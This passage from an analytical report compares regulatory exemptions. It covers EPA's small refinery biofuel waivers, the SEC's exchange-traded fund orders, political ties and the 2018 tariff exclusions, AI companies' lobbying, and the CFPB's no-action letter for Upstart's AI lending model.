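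Congress did not define that phrase. It told EPA to consult the Department of Energy and to consider the department's study of the question along with "other economic factors". The department's first study, in 2009, found that no small refinery would suffer such hardship, because all of them could buy credits in a competitive market. A Senate committee asked the department to revisit the question and to hear from the refineries. The second study, in 2011, assumed that refineries buying credits might pay more than those that blended their own fuel, and it found hardship at 14 of them.

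The department still uses the 2011 study's two-part scoring system. The first part measures whether the standard burdens a refinery more than its competitors, for instance because it cannot easily borrow or local drivers don't want biofuel. The second measures whether compliance would threaten the refinery's viability. At first, a refinery normally had to pass a threshold on both parts.

Only refineries that received the original exemption may petition, so no new ones can join the class. In August 2026 EPA rejected one refinery's petition because the refinery had never sent the letter that the original rules required to confirm its size. Refineries in the class still cannot claim an exemption for any year in which they exceed 75,000 barrels a day, and another refinery was ineligible for 2025 for that reason.

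### From eight exemptions a year to thirty-five

EPA granted 23 of the 43 petitions it received for 2013 to 2015, and 85 of the 99 it received for 2016 to 2018. The table's yearly figures up to 2018 show EPA's original decisions, as Independent Ag Network's *EPA Releases More SRE Data* (2019) and other trade publications reported them. The later figures combine the decisions EPA issued in four batches between August 2025 and August 2026, and count half exemptions as grants.

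| Year of fuel | Petitions | Granted in full or in part | Credits exempted (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 16 | 8 | 190 |
| 2014 | 13 | 8 | 210 |
| 2015 | 14 | 7 | 290 |
| 2016 | 20 | 19 | 790 |
| 2017 | 37 | 35 | 1,820 |
| 2018 | 42 | 31 | 1,430 |
| 2019 | 29 | 29 | 1,460 |
| 2020 | 30 | 24 | 770 |
| 2021 | 28 | 25 | 1,060 |
| 2022 | 26 | 22 | 830 |
| 2023 | 34 | 26 | 930 |
| 2024 | 38 | 28 | 1,130 |
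| 2025 | 34 | 29 | 1,760 |

The surge began after officials loosened the test. In December 2015, members of Congress directed the Department of Energy to recommend a half exemption for any refinery that passed either threshold, and added that a profitable refinery could still suffer hardship. A Senate committee then told EPA to follow the department's recommendations. In 2017 a federal appeals court, the Tenth Circuit, ruled that EPA had been wrong to require refineries to show a threat to their survival. Under the first Trump administration, EPA gave full exemptions to refineries for which the department had recommended half.

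By 2018 the exemptions covered 13.4 billion gallons of gasoline and diesel, up from 2.3 billion in 2014. The government's energy statistics agency, EIA, calculated that the 2018 exemptions removed 7.4% of the renewable fuel required that year.

Outsiders could see the total exemptions but not which refineries received them. According to Biodiesel Magazine's *EPA provides data on 2016, 2017 RFS waivers in letter to Grassley*, an EPA official told senators that the agency treated petitioners' names and its decisions as confidential business information. News reports in April 2018 nevertheless said that exemptions had gone to Andeavor, then one of the country's largest refiners, and to CVR Energy, which the investor Carl Icahn controlled. EPA now publishes some details of petitions filed since July 2022, but its analysis of each refinery remains confidential, so competitors cannot check whether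 it treated similar refineries alike.

### HollyFrontier and the denials of 2022

Biofuel producers challenged three of the exemptions in court, arguing that an "extension" can only prolong something that still exists, so a refinery whose exemption had lapsed could never get another. The Tenth Circuit agreed in 2020. EPA had granted only seven exemptions for 2015, so at most seven refineries could have been continuously exempt, and most of the later grants would have been unlawful under the court's reading.

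The Supreme Court reversed that ruling by six votes to three in *HollyFrontier Cheyenne Refining v. Renewable Fuels Association* (2021). The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Holds Small Refineries Remain Eligible for Renewable Fuel Standard Exemptions* (2021) explains that a refinery can receive a new exemption even if it has not had one for every year of the programme. Justice Neil Gorsuch compared such a refinery to a student who asks for an extension on a paper after the deadline. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, in dissent, thought the ordinary meaning of "extension" required an exemption that was still in effect.

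If a single year of compliance ended a refinery's eligibility for good, its owner would have a reason to petition every year, even when the refinery could comfortably comply. The Court's reading removes that reason, but it also means that the group of possible applicants does not shrink as refineries learn to comply. Congress may have wanted the group to shrink when it made the exemptions temporary.

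The Biden administration then tried to end the exemptions. In April and June 2022, EPA denied 105 petitions from 39 refineries, covering fuel from 2016 to 2021. It reasoned that every refinery pays the same for credits and recovers the cost by charging more for its fuel, so none suffers hardship from the standard. The following year it denied 26 more petitions.

The denials included 31 petitions for 2018 that EPA had previously granted. EPA estimated that the refineries with denied petitions for that year now needed 1.4 billion credits, and it feared that so much sudden demand would disrupt the market. It therefore let the refineries file corrected reports without handing over any more credits, so they kept the money their exemptions had saved them.

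Two appeals courts set the 2022 denials aside, although the Supreme Court later ruled that one of them was the wrong court to hear the case. The other, the D.C. Circuit, held in 2024 that EPA had considered only compliance costs and should also have considered a refinery's wider economic condition. The judges also found too little evidence that each petitioning refinery recovered its costs in full. A refinery may fail to do so if, for example, it buys its credits late, when they cost more than the amount already built into fuel prices.

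### The decisions of 2025 and 2026

EPA cleared most of the backlog on 22 August 2025, when it decided 175 petitions. It granted 63 in full and 77 by half, and the exemptions came to 5.34 billion credits (EPA, 2025). EPA now follows the department's score unless other evidence clearly contradicts it. A refinery that passes both thresholds gets a full exemption, and one that passes only one gets half.

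EPA argues that half exemptions are fairer because giving full relief to every refinery with a moderate or severe burden would leave the moderately burdened ones better off. That is a sound criticism of the agency's own practice in 2017 and 2018.

Much of the 2025 relief was worth little because refineries that had already complied got their old credits back, and those from 2022 or earlier had expired. *Seven Points on EPA's SRE Decision*, by the ethanol trade group Growth Energy, estimates that only 1.41 billion credits were for years in which refineries could still use them. In a few earlier cases, EPA had let individual refineries create new credits to replace expired ones. It refused to do this for dozens of refineries in 2025 because about 3.3 billion new credits would have flooded the market and discouraged investment in renewable fuel.

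EPA reported granting 14 of 16 petitions in a second batch in November 2025, and it granted three of six on 3 August 2026 (EPA, 2026). It was more generous for 2025 fuel, granting 18 full exemptions and 11 half exemptions among 34 refineries on 31 August 2026. For 2024 fuel, only six of the 28 successful petitions had won a full exemption. EPA attributes the increase to more requests and to changes in the refineries' finances. The Department of Energy is reviewing whether its 15-year-old scoring method still suits the market.

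### Who pays for an exemption

EPA sets the percentage that each company must meet by dividing the required national volume of renewable fuel by the volume of gasoline and diesel it expects non-exempt companies to sell. Suppose EPA requires 20 billion gallons of renewable fuel and expects companies to sell 180 billion gallons of gasoline and diesel. If no company is exempt, the standard is 20 ÷ 180, or 11.1%.

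Suppose EPA then exempts refineries that make 18 billion of those gallons. The other companies still owe 11.1%, but on only 162 billion gallons, so they supply 18 billion gallons of renewable fuel instead of 20 billion. Biofuel producers and the farmers who sell them crops bear the loss.

EPA can prevent that loss by reallocating it, which means spreading the original 20 billion gallons over the 162 billion non-exempt gallons. This raises the standard to 12.3%. A non-exempt refiner selling 10 billion gallons then needs about 1.23 billion credits instead of 1.11 billion. If credits cost a dollar each, other refiners' exemptions add about $120 million a year to its bill.

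Drivers may be paying that cost. EPA's studies indicate that, nationally, refiners recover the cost of credits through higher gasoline and diesel prices. An exempt refinery sells at the same market price but doesn't have to buy credits. If refiners recover the full cost and credits sell for a dollar, an exempt refinery keeps an extra 11 cents a gallon, or 12 cents after reallocation. In the example, the exempt refineries would gain about $2 billion a year, or $2.2 billion after reallocation.

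The size of this gain depends on how much of its costs each refinery can recover, and EPA says it lacks the local price data to work that out. The department calculates its viability score as if refineries recover nothing, and EPA admits that this probably overstates their costs. Some exemptions may therefore compensate refineries for costs they have already recovered from customers.

For years, exemptions reduced the amount of renewable fuel. EPA (2026) says it changed this in 2020 by estimating future exemptions from a three-year average and setting the standard accordingly. It estimated 990 million credits for 2025 but exempted 770 million more than that. In October 2026 it proposed to recover the whole difference from other companies in 2026 and 2027, according to Biomass Magazine's *EPA proposes 2 options for reallocating waived 2025 RFS blending obligations*. Reuters' *EPA proposes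 full reallocation of refinery biofuel exemptions* (2026) describes the proposal as an appeal to farm-state voters before the congressional elections. Public comments closed on 4 December.

Large refiners object to paying for the exemptions. Their trade association called reallocation "inexplicable" when EPA raised the idea in 2025, according to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *AFPM responds to EPA actions on RFS small refinery waiver backlog*. Ethanol producers want every exempted gallon reallocated. The two groups agree on little about the standard, but each has a strong reason to fight any exemption whose cost falls on its own members.

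Congress has considered replacing the petitions with fixed rules. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) describes one House plan in *H.R. 1346, Nationwide Consumer and Fuel Retailer Choice Act of 2025* (2026). From 2028 the bill would have ended hardship petitions and given an automatic 75% exemption to companies whose refineries together produced less than 75,000 barrels a day in 2025. Small refineries with large owners would mostly have lost access to exemptions, though a separate, capped exemption would have covered refineries about to close. EPA could not have shifted the obligations waived by the 75% exemptions to other companies, so CBO expected demand for soybean oil to fall, crop prices to drop and farm subsidies to rise. It estimated that the bill would cost the federal government $2.3 billion overall by 2036.

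The House passed the bill by 218 votes to 203, according to OPIS's *House Passes Standalone E15 Bill After Decoupling From Farm Package*. A Senate committee preferred a different formula. According to Bureaucracy Times' *A Farm Bill Fuel Provision Could Shift Billions in Refinery Costs* (2026), that formula would have given standing relief to certain refineries that had won an exemption before and had petitioned by 1 June 2026. EPA would have had to reallocate most of the exempted volume, which CBO thought could cost other refiners billions of dollars a year.

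Both plans relied on past dates, so each would have replaced the existing closed class with another. Neither appears likely to pass soon. The compromise that congressional leaders released in December 2026 leaves the petition process unchanged, according to AgWired's *Farm Bill Compromise Includes E15* (2026).

### The SEC's orders for exchange-traded funds

A mutual fund pools investors' money to buy stocks, bonds or other assets. Investors buy its shares from the fund and sell them back to it at a price the fund calculates once a day from the value of its holdings. Investors in an exchange-traded fund (ETF) trade its shares with each other on a stock exchange throughout the day.

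Large trading firms keep an ETF's market price close to the value of its holdings. If the ETF's shares trade above that value, a firm can buy the stocks the fund holds, exchange them with the fund for a large block of new ETF shares, and sell those at a profit. The extra supply pushes the price down. If the shares trade below that value, the firm does the reverse.

This arrangement did not fit the Investment Company Act of 1940, which Congress wrote for funds that deal directly with their investors. Ordinary ETF investors cannot return a few shares to the fund for cash, and the price they pay on the exchange may differ slightly from the value of the fund's holdings. But section 6(c) of the act lets the SEC exempt any person or class of persons if doing so serves the public interest and is consistent with protecting investors.

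The SEC used that power in 1992 for a fund that tracked the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The fund began trading in January 1993 and became one of the largest in the world. Every company that wanted to offer its own ETFs then needed an order too. Applicants paid lawyers to draft a request, negotiated with SEC staff and often waited many months, even when they proposed nothing new.

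The terms depended partly on when a company applied. An ETF's "basket" is the set of assets it exchanges for a block of its shares. Orders issued before about 2006 gave companies considerable freedom over what went into a basket, while later ones usually required it to mirror the fund's whole portfolio, with limited exceptions. The later requirement is harder to meet for a bond fund, because a trading firm may be unable to find every bond the fund owns. Many orders also let a company launch more funds on the same terms, so an early applicant could open a new ETF years later with more freedom than a newcomer offering an almost identical product.

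The market for funds that aim to multiply an index's daily return was even harder to enter. A few companies obtained orders for these leveraged ETFs before the SEC stopped granting them around 2010 over concerns about the funds' heavy use of derivatives. Those companies could keep their existing funds and add new ones, so the freeze, though meant as a safety measure, also protected them from new competitors.

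The SEC first proposed a general rule for exchange-traded funds in March 2008 but did not adopt it, and kept issuing individual orders for another 11 years. It adopted Rule 6c-11 in September 2019, when there were about 2,000 ETFs. Under the rule, a fund can start without an individual order if it publishes its holdings every day and discloses how much its market price has differed from the value of those holdings, among other conditions. It may use custom baskets if it has written procedures to protect investors.

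A year later, the SEC withdrew the individual orders that the rule had made unnecessary. Older companies lost their special terms on baskets, and newer ones gained similar flexibility. The SEC also dropped a common condition that required an estimate of each fund's value every 15 seconds, because it concluded that professional traders relied on their own calculations. The SEC could judge that condition because it had years of experience with funds that followed it.

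The rule does not cover every ETF. The original S&P 500 fund, which has an unusual legal structure, still operates under its own order. Leveraged funds remained outside the rule until 2020, when a second rule let new companies offer them, generally with up to twice an index's daily return. The few existing funds that aimed for three times the return could continue, but that group was closed to new funds.

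The general rule also did not cover mutual funds that offer ETF shares as one class of their own shares. Vanguard obtained permission for this in 2000 and held a patent on the design until 2023. Dozens of other companies then sought the same permission, and the SEC granted it to Dimensional Fund Advisors in November 2025, as individual orders started to multiply again for funds outside the rule.

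### Why only one agency reached a general rule

Section 6(c) lets the SEC exempt classes as well as individual applicants, so the agency could turn its standard order into a rule without going back to Congress. EPA, by contrast, has to judge hardship refinery by refinery. When it tried in 2022 to apply one economic theory to all of them, the D.C. Circuit objected that the theory did not fit the evidence for each petitioner. EPA's current scoring method comes closer to a general rule, but a refinery can still argue that its circumstances call for a different result.

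A new ETF competed with existing funds but did not increase their legal duties, so established fund companies had little reason to sue, especially when they could apply for exemptions themselves. A refinery's exemption, by contrast, reduces biofuel sales or raises other refiners' obligations. A refusal leaves the refinery with a bill that may run to millions of dollars, so someone loses money whichever way EPA decides.

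The SEC also learned more from ETF orders than EPA did from refinery exemptions. The orders replaced the protection in the 1940 act with disclosure and a trading mechanism, and the SEC could watch whether prices stayed close to the value of the holdings. A refinery's exemption comes with no substitute duty, so EPA learns little from it beyond what happens to the refinery's finances. The agency did learn something about fuel markets, but the courts rejected its attempt to deny every petition on that basis.

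Finally, most ETF orders had no end date, whereas a refinery needs a new exemption every year. Annual renewal is a reasonable way to keep exemptions from outlasting the hardship that justified them, but it also means that EPA has to decide the same dispute every year, often years late, and unwind transactions that companies made in the meantime.

### Whether either was an exemption cascade

The ETF orders look like a cascade. Applicants routinely cited earlier orders as precedents and copied their wording, and SEC staff reused the conditions. Each order made the next one easier to get, which is the cost-lowering mechanism Volokh describes. In 2020 the SEC created a faster review for fund applications that are substantially identical to two recently approved ones. Investor demand would have brought many applicants anyway, but the earlier orders shaped the terms they asked for and received.

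The refinery exemptions look much more like the result of many firms meeting the same criterion. The 2022 denials involved 39 refineries, the August 2025 decisions 38 and the latest annual round 34. The hundreds of petitions therefore came largely from the same few dozen refineries applying year after year, and no newcomer could join them. The number of grants rose after Congress, a court and a new administration relaxed the test, and fell to zero when another administration rejected the theory behind it. EPA would have found it harder to stop granting exemptions if earlier grants had been driving later ones.

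Still, earlier grants may have encouraged some of the petitions. Petitions for a single year rose from 14 to 42 as approval became likely, although high credit prices gave refineries a reason to apply anyway. Reallocation could also create a feedback loop, because when EPA exempts one small refinery and raises the standard for the rest, a small refinery without an exemption faces higher costs and has a somewhat stronger claim of hardship the next year. In the worked example, its obligation rises by a ninth, which might be enough to qualify a refinery that would otherwise have narrowly fallen short. Checking whether this has happened would require EPA's confidential files.

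## Who obtains individual relief from tariffs

EPA's secrecy about refinery petitions makes it hard for outsiders to check whether well-connected companies did better than others. American trade officials were more open about exemptions from the 2018 tariffs on Chinese goods. They published companies' requests and the decisions on them, and economists have since compared those decisions with the companies' political donations. This comparison is the best available evidence on whether influence affects case-by-case relief.

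### Theories of regulatory capture

The economist George Stigler argued in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971) that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which officials design and run mainly for its benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, although people now identify the article with the idea.

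According to ProMarket (2021), Stigler relied on Mancur Olson's work on why some groups organise and others don't. Suppose a tariff costs each of 100 million households $2 a year and brings ten steelmakers $20 million each. Few people will fight the tariff to save $2, but every steelmaker can afford a lobbyist. Politicians therefore hear from the steelmakers, who can also offer them campaign money and jobs after they leave office.

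Another essay in ProMarket argues that Stigler overclaimed by presenting this as the general rule. Industries sometimes lose, and their members often want different things. Large and small refiners, for example, disagree over biofuel exemptions.

Later theories of capture don't require a bargain. Officials may depend on a company for the facts they need to regulate it, and the company can choose which facts to supply. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes fast, companies know much more about it than regulators do, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Officials can also come to share an industry's outlook because they admire its leaders or belong to the same social circles, which scholars call cultural capture. An honest official may then grant a bad waiver because the applicant's view seems like common sense.

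*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) partly counters this argument by contending that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules that keep out competitors. However, officials have since accused frontier developers of "moat-digging" over an antitrust exemption. The paper also warns that doctors, lawyers, teachers and other groups threatened by AI may try to sway a regulator. Regulatory capture can therefore also lead to an AI company being refused an exemption, just as car dealers' lobbying helped keep Rivian out of Ohio.

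Regulatory capture is easier to allege than to prove. In the introduction to *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2013) argue that an accuser should say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry sought the change and that its efforts caused a good part of it. According to New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, they think most accusers make no serious attempt to show that the industry caused the change. Because people disagree about the public interest, Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that a statute's purpose can be used instead.

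Moss and Carpenter also distinguish strong capture, in which regulation does the public more harm than good, from weak capture, in which special interests make regulation less useful but it still does more good than harm. They suspect that strong capture is much rarer. A safety rule with a few undeserved exemptions will usually be a case of weak capture, and the remedy is to end the exemptions and keep the rule.

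### Why individual decisions are more exposed

Lowering a tariff for everyone helps a whole industry, so each company has a reason to let another pay for the campaign. A company has more reason to spend money on influence when it seeks an exemption for itself, because it would keep the whole gain.

Officials also have more freedom in individual cases. They must apply phrases such as "severe economic harm" to facts that come mostly from the applicant, and two honest officials could decide the same application differently. When an agency decides thousands of applications, journalists and opponents can follow only a few.

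However, an agency that publishes its applications and decisions leaves a record that researchers can search for favouritism, while legislators who write a general rule may leave no record of who asked for it. Washington's car-sales law, for instance, names no manufacturer, and outsiders know that it fitted exactly three companies partly because its sponsor said so.

A docket is more useful when opponents use it to object. *Protection for Free?* (Ludema, Mayda and Mishra, 2013) studied requests to Congress between 1999 and 2006 to suspend tariffs on particular goods, and found that Congress was less likely to grant a suspension when more competing American producers objected. Those producers had money at stake, but members of the public rarely have enough at stake to watch a docket. *U.S.-China Trade* (2021), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies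 for Congress, found that only 5% of about 14,100 early requests for relief from the 2018 tariffs and 15% of about 39,000 later ones drew any public comment.

### Political ties and the 2018 tariffs

The Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR) imposed the tariffs in stages from July 2018, at rates of up to 25%. Companies could ask it to exclude particular products. Officials considered whether a product was available only from China, whether the tariff would cause severe economic harm, and whether the product was important to "Made in China 2025", the Chinese government's plan to lead in advanced manufacturing.

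Any company importing a product covered by a tariff exclusion could use that exclusion, so it was legally more general than American Express's exemption. But officials usually based its wording on the product the applicant had described. That description could be much narrower than the standard tariff category, so some exclusions may have helped few other companies.

*The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants* (Fotak, Lee and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the 7,015 applications, out of 52,747, that came from publicly traded companies with complete data. USTR approved 14.6% of these 7,015. The researchers measured each company's political ties by its lobbying spending and by donations to candidates from its political action committee, a fund that collects money from employees and shareholders. They used figures from the 2016 election cycle, before the tariffs existed, and divided them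 by the company's total assets so that size alone would not make a company seem well connected.

They then compared companies that were similar in size, profitability, industry and other respects to estimate how the chance of approval varied with each kind of tie. The table gives the results for an increase of one standard deviation, a measure of how widely companies differ.

| Increase of one standard deviation in | Change in the chance of approval (percentage points) |
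|---|---|
| Donations to Republicans | +3.94 |
| Donations to Democrats | −3.40 |
| Lobbying costs | +2.15 |

Republicans controlled the White House throughout. The larger Republican donations would raise the chance of approval from the average of 14.6% to about 18.5%, and the larger Democratic ones would lower it to about 11.2%. Donations to senators on the committee that oversees trade were more strongly associated with the outcome than donations to politicians in general. Companies whose lobbyists had worked in the Trump administration, or later joined it, were also more likely to get approval, but donors to the president's inauguration were not.

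The official criteria still mattered more. USTR almost never granted exclusions for products on the "Made in China 2025" list, which made up 38.6% of the sample. Fotak and colleagues estimate that being on the list cut the chance of approval by 67 percentage points, which they call nearly implausible. If USTR rejected almost every listed product, it must have approved about 24% of the others, so the average gap can't have been much more than 24 points. The smaller estimates in the table may be more reliable, but they are best treated as approximate.

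By the researchers' estimate, political ties added a net 94 approvals to a total that would otherwise have been about 930. Some companies lost exclusions they would have won if they had not donated to Democrats. Share prices suggest that one approval was worth about $51 million to the median company.

### Did the donations cause the approvals?

The timing supports a causal reading. Share prices fell when the government announced the tariffs, which suggests that investors had not expected them, so companies probably did not donate in 2016 to escape them. Differences between products don't seem to explain the result either, because it held among companies that applied for the same product code and received different answers.

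The opposite effects of donations to the two parties are harder to explain without political favoritism than the effect of lobbying. Companies that spend more on lobbyists may simply write better applications, and the lobbying estimate lost statistical significance in several of the stricter tests. Better applications would not explain why donors to Democrats did worse. Fotak and colleagues conclude that politicians were rewarding supporters and punishing opponents.

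That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The 7,015 decisions involve only about 360 companies, which filed about 19 applications each on average, and only about a third of those companies had a political action committee. Most donors also gave to both parties. Companies choose whom to support, so those that favoured Republicans may have differed from the rest in ways that no one measured.

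The donations were also small. The average company gave Republicans about $2 for every $1 million of its assets, or less than $15,000 for a company with assets of $7.3 billion, roughly the typical size in the sample. A gift that small probably did not buy benefits worth tens of millions of dollars by itself. It may instead have been a sign of wider ties, such as friendly executives or a senator willing to call the agency. According to press reports that the researchers collected, members of Congress from both parties intervened for particular applicants. If the donations were a sign of such ties, banning corporate donations would not have stopped allies from doing better.

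The researchers also examined 14,671 requests to the Department of Commerce for relief from separate tariffs on steel and aluminium, and found no link between political spending and approval. They attribute this to better oversight, since an inspector general monitored the process and the public could object to requests. But Commerce approved almost 89% of these requests, so applicants had much less need to compete for approval.

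In 2019, the Commerce Department's inspector general found that domestic producers had exerted "improper influence" over the steel process, according to Reason. A test of applicants' donations would not detect this influence, because the producers were objecting to other companies' requests. In 2020, Commerce set up general exclusions for some products, according to GAO's *Steel and Aluminum Tariffs* (2021). The SEC had similarly replaced its individual orders for exchange-traded funds with a rule.

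One administration made all of the China decisions. The researchers told the Cato Institute that they were only just obtaining data on the relatively few exclusions the Biden administration had handled. Their results show that American institutions failed to prevent the pattern, but not that other governments would behave the same way.

### Unexplained decisions

GAO looked at how USTR made its decisions but did not test for political influence. Across the programme, USTR denied about 46,000 of 53,000 requests, usually because the applicant had not shown severe economic harm. By the end of 2020, importers had avoided about $14 billion in tariffs and the government had collected almost $71 billion.

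USTR received so many requests that it hired contractors to do most of the initial work. The first reviewer spent 10 to 15 minutes on each request, and a more experienced one spent about the same or less. The agency's general counsel then made recommendations to the US Trade Representative, who never overturned one. A single memorandum recommended 4,416 denials.

GAO's auditors read 16 case files, 12 on new exclusions and four on extensions. Before requests reached the general counsel, USTR was supposed to check that it had treated each company's requests consistently. It did this too late in two of the 11 files where the check applied, and recorded no date in two others. In another file, the general counsel recommended approval after an earlier reviewer had recommended denial, without recording a reason for the change. USTR told applicants the main reason when it denied a request but gave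 no reason when it approved one.

Sixteen files are too few to show how common these faults were, and none of the faults proves favouritism. But the unexplained reversal shows a point at which favouritism could have influenced a decision without leaving a trace. Competitors could see who had won but not why. USTR put its procedures in writing in February 2022, and GAO closed its recommendations. Written procedures make decisions easier to audit, but USTR would still need to publish a reason for each approval for competitors to understand it.

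### The exemptions of 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, President Trump imposed much broader tariffs under an emergency-powers law. The administration exempted whole categories of goods by order instead of setting up a similar application process. *Tariff Exemptions* (2026), by the American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, estimates that these exemptions covered about 38% of American imports by value, including goods that were already subject to separate national-security tariffs or likely to be. After the Supreme Court struck the tariffs down in February 2026, the president used another law to impose a 10% tariff for 150 days and exempted about 62% of imports.

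American Action Forum reports that large companies were the main direct beneficiaries of the tariff exemptions, which it says may reflect their lobbying power. For example, the exemptions for electronics and computer chips helped Apple and Nvidia. But those companies also import large amounts of the exempted goods, and officials had a reason of their own to hold down consumer prices, so the pattern alone doesn't show that lobbying worked.

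Groundwork Collaborative, an advocacy group critical of the tariffs, alleges that officials secretly granted exemptions to well-connected companies. It reports that lobbying firms earned more than $14.6 million from tariff work, compared with the previous record of $5.3 million in 2018. Higher tariffs would have increased demand for lobbyists even if officials had ignored the lobbying.

No published study appears to have tested whether political ties affected these newer exemptions. Such a study would be harder than the one on the 2018 tariffs because no comparable list of unsuccessful applicants exists. The newer exemptions are more general in form because they cover whole categories of goods, but outsiders can learn less about who asked for them.

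### How AI companies seek influence

Research on how AI companies influence policy describes their methods better than their results. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with policy experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups in January and February 2024. They did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed the experts a list of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most.

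Experts in 15 of the interviews named agenda-setting, which means steering officials towards some problems and solutions and away from others, for example by claiming that regulation would help China win an AI race. Experts named direct advocacy, such as private meetings, in 13 interviews; influence over academic research in 10; and control of information, usually by withholding it, in 9. They named the high status of technology executives in 7, the media in 7, and donations and gifts in only 4.

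Most of the experts worried that influence would produce weak rules or none. A former congressional staffer gave the example of an exemption for particular companies. Two others mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister who had joined the AI company Mistral and lobbied for a provision in the European Union's AI Act that would have exempted the company from some duties. Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy.

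These interviews are now mainly of historical interest. They took place before the AI Act came into force and before any American state had regulated frontier developers, so companies had few duties to seek relief from. The counts also show how many experts thought a channel was important, not how much it changed policy.

A more recent study, Birhane, Angius and colleagues' *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), lists 27 mechanisms of capture and finds 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common types involved shaping public debate and evading or disputing existing laws. The paper calls capture an emergency but says it did not try to measure how much capture occurs. Its definition is also much broader than Carpenter and Moss's, under which breaking copyright law is not capture unless the company also changes how officials write or enforce the law.

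According to a count cited by Wei and colleagues, the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% in 2023, and industry hired 85% of them. OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and about $3 million in 2025. Anthropic also reported spending about $3 million in 2025.

Campaign contributions are much larger. Leading the Future, a political group, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments to support candidates friendly to the AI industry. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. AI companies were therefore funding opposing campaigns, which makes it less likely that the industry as a whole was buying a single policy.

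This evidence doesn't measure who wins individual AI exemptions. Companies also lobby on chips, copyright, energy and general legislation, and their disclosures rarely show how much they spent on a particular waiver. A test like the one on tariffs would need the names of both the AI companies that agencies exempted and those they turned down. It would also need many more decisions than agencies have made so far, since even the tariff study compared only about 360 companies.

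## Upstart's no-action letter for AI lending

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued its first no-action letter in September 2017, to Upstart, whose online platform helps banks decide who gets a personal loan and at what interest rate. Upstart's machine-learning model considers an applicant's school, degree and job as well as their credit history and income. The letter and its replacement lasted almost five years, until Upstart asked the bureau to end the arrangement.

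Upstart wanted to reach people with short credit histories, who tend to get lower conventional credit scores even when they have always paid on time. Its typical borrower was about 28. Upstart's *Request for a No-Action Letter* (2017) describes a test in which the company priced its borrowers' loans again with a simpler model that used only income and credit-report data. Borrowers would have paid an average of 23.5% a year under the simpler model, compared with 16.7% under Upstart's own. However, these people had all borrowed through Upstart, so its model had already rated them favourably. Among all applicants, the gap was 5.6 percentage points instead of 6.8.

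### The legal risk in education data

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. In 2017 the bureau's Regulation B, which implements the act, also recognised disparate impact, the doctrine that a lender can break the law with a practice that looks neutral but disproportionately harms a protected group. The lender can defend the practice by showing that it meets a legitimate business need, unless a less harmful practice would meet the same need.

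Education data can act as a proxy for race because American universities differ greatly in their racial make-up. A model that never receives an applicant's race may still learn to charge the graduates of one university more, and if most of them are Black, Black borrowers will tend to pay more. This could happen even if the model predicts defaults accurately. Because Upstart's model uses its variables in combination, nobody can rule this out by reading the list of them, and someone has to test the model's decisions.

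Upstart believed its model complied with the law, but it told the bureau it could not be sure what it had to do to prevent or correct discrimination as the model and its applicant pool changed. It said this uncertainty had made it harder to raise capital and had discouraged it from marketing its loans more widely.

### What the letter promised

D'Angelo (2017), who signed the letter for the bureau, wrote that staff had "no present intention to recommend" action against Upstart under the act or Regulation B. The letter ran for three years and covered one model for unsecured personal loans, as Upstart had described it in its request and in a confidential compliance plan. Staff could revoke the letter at any time and for any reason. If Upstart had supplied inaccurate facts or broken its commitments, staff could also recommend action over its past conduct.

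An appendix states that the letter is not a waiver, a safe harbour or an interpretation of the law, and does not bind the bureau. A rejected applicant could still sue, and Cross River Bank, which made the loans using Upstart's model, received no assurance. CFPB (2025) described the letter as a commitment not to enforce the act against Upstart's use of AI, which overstates what staff had promised.

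In return, Upstart agreed to test its model for unfair results, compare its decisions with those of a model that did not use unconventional data, and share the findings with the bureau. It also had to tell the bureau before making new variables available to the live model, and it could not claim that the bureau had endorsed its product.

### The results published in 2019

In August 2019, the CFPB published some of the findings in *An update on credit access and the Bureau's first No-Action Letter*. It reported that Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model would have, at average rates 16% lower. Approvals rose by 23% to 29% in every racial, ethnic and sex group tested, and average rates fell by 15% to 17%. Applicants under 25 were 32% more likely to get a loan, and those earning less than $50,000 were 13% more likely.

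Upstart (2020) reported larger gains the following year, as the table shows. "Near-prime" applicants are those with middling credit scores, from 620 to 660.

| Upstart's model compared with a traditional model | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra approvals, all applicants | 27% | 44% |
| Reduction in average rate, all applicants (percentage points) | 3.57 | 4.79 |
| Extra approvals, near-prime applicants | 95% | 105% |
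| Reduction in average rate, near-prime applicants (percentage points) | 5.42 | 6.93 |

Upstart produced all of these figures. The bureau did not repeat the analyses, and it published the 2019 highlights with the company's permission. The traditional model was hypothetical, so the comparison does not show how Upstart would have performed against a competing bank's best model. The figures also combine the effects of machine learning and unconventional data, so they do not show whether Upstart could have dropped the education data and kept most of the improvement.

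A lending model can raise approvals by a similar percentage for every group and still treat the groups unequally. Suppose a traditional model approves 40 of every 100 white applicants and 20 of every 100 Black applicants. If a new model raises approvals by 25% in both groups, it approves 50 and 25. More Black applicants get loans, but white applicants are still twice as likely to be approved, and the gap has grown from 20 percentage points to 25.

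The bureau also reported that Upstart's tests found no disparities requiring further analysis for minority, female or older applicants. Because those tests used the traditional model as their benchmark, they could show that Upstart's model was no worse than conventional lending, but they could not rule out the possibility of a fairer model.

### The dispute over education data

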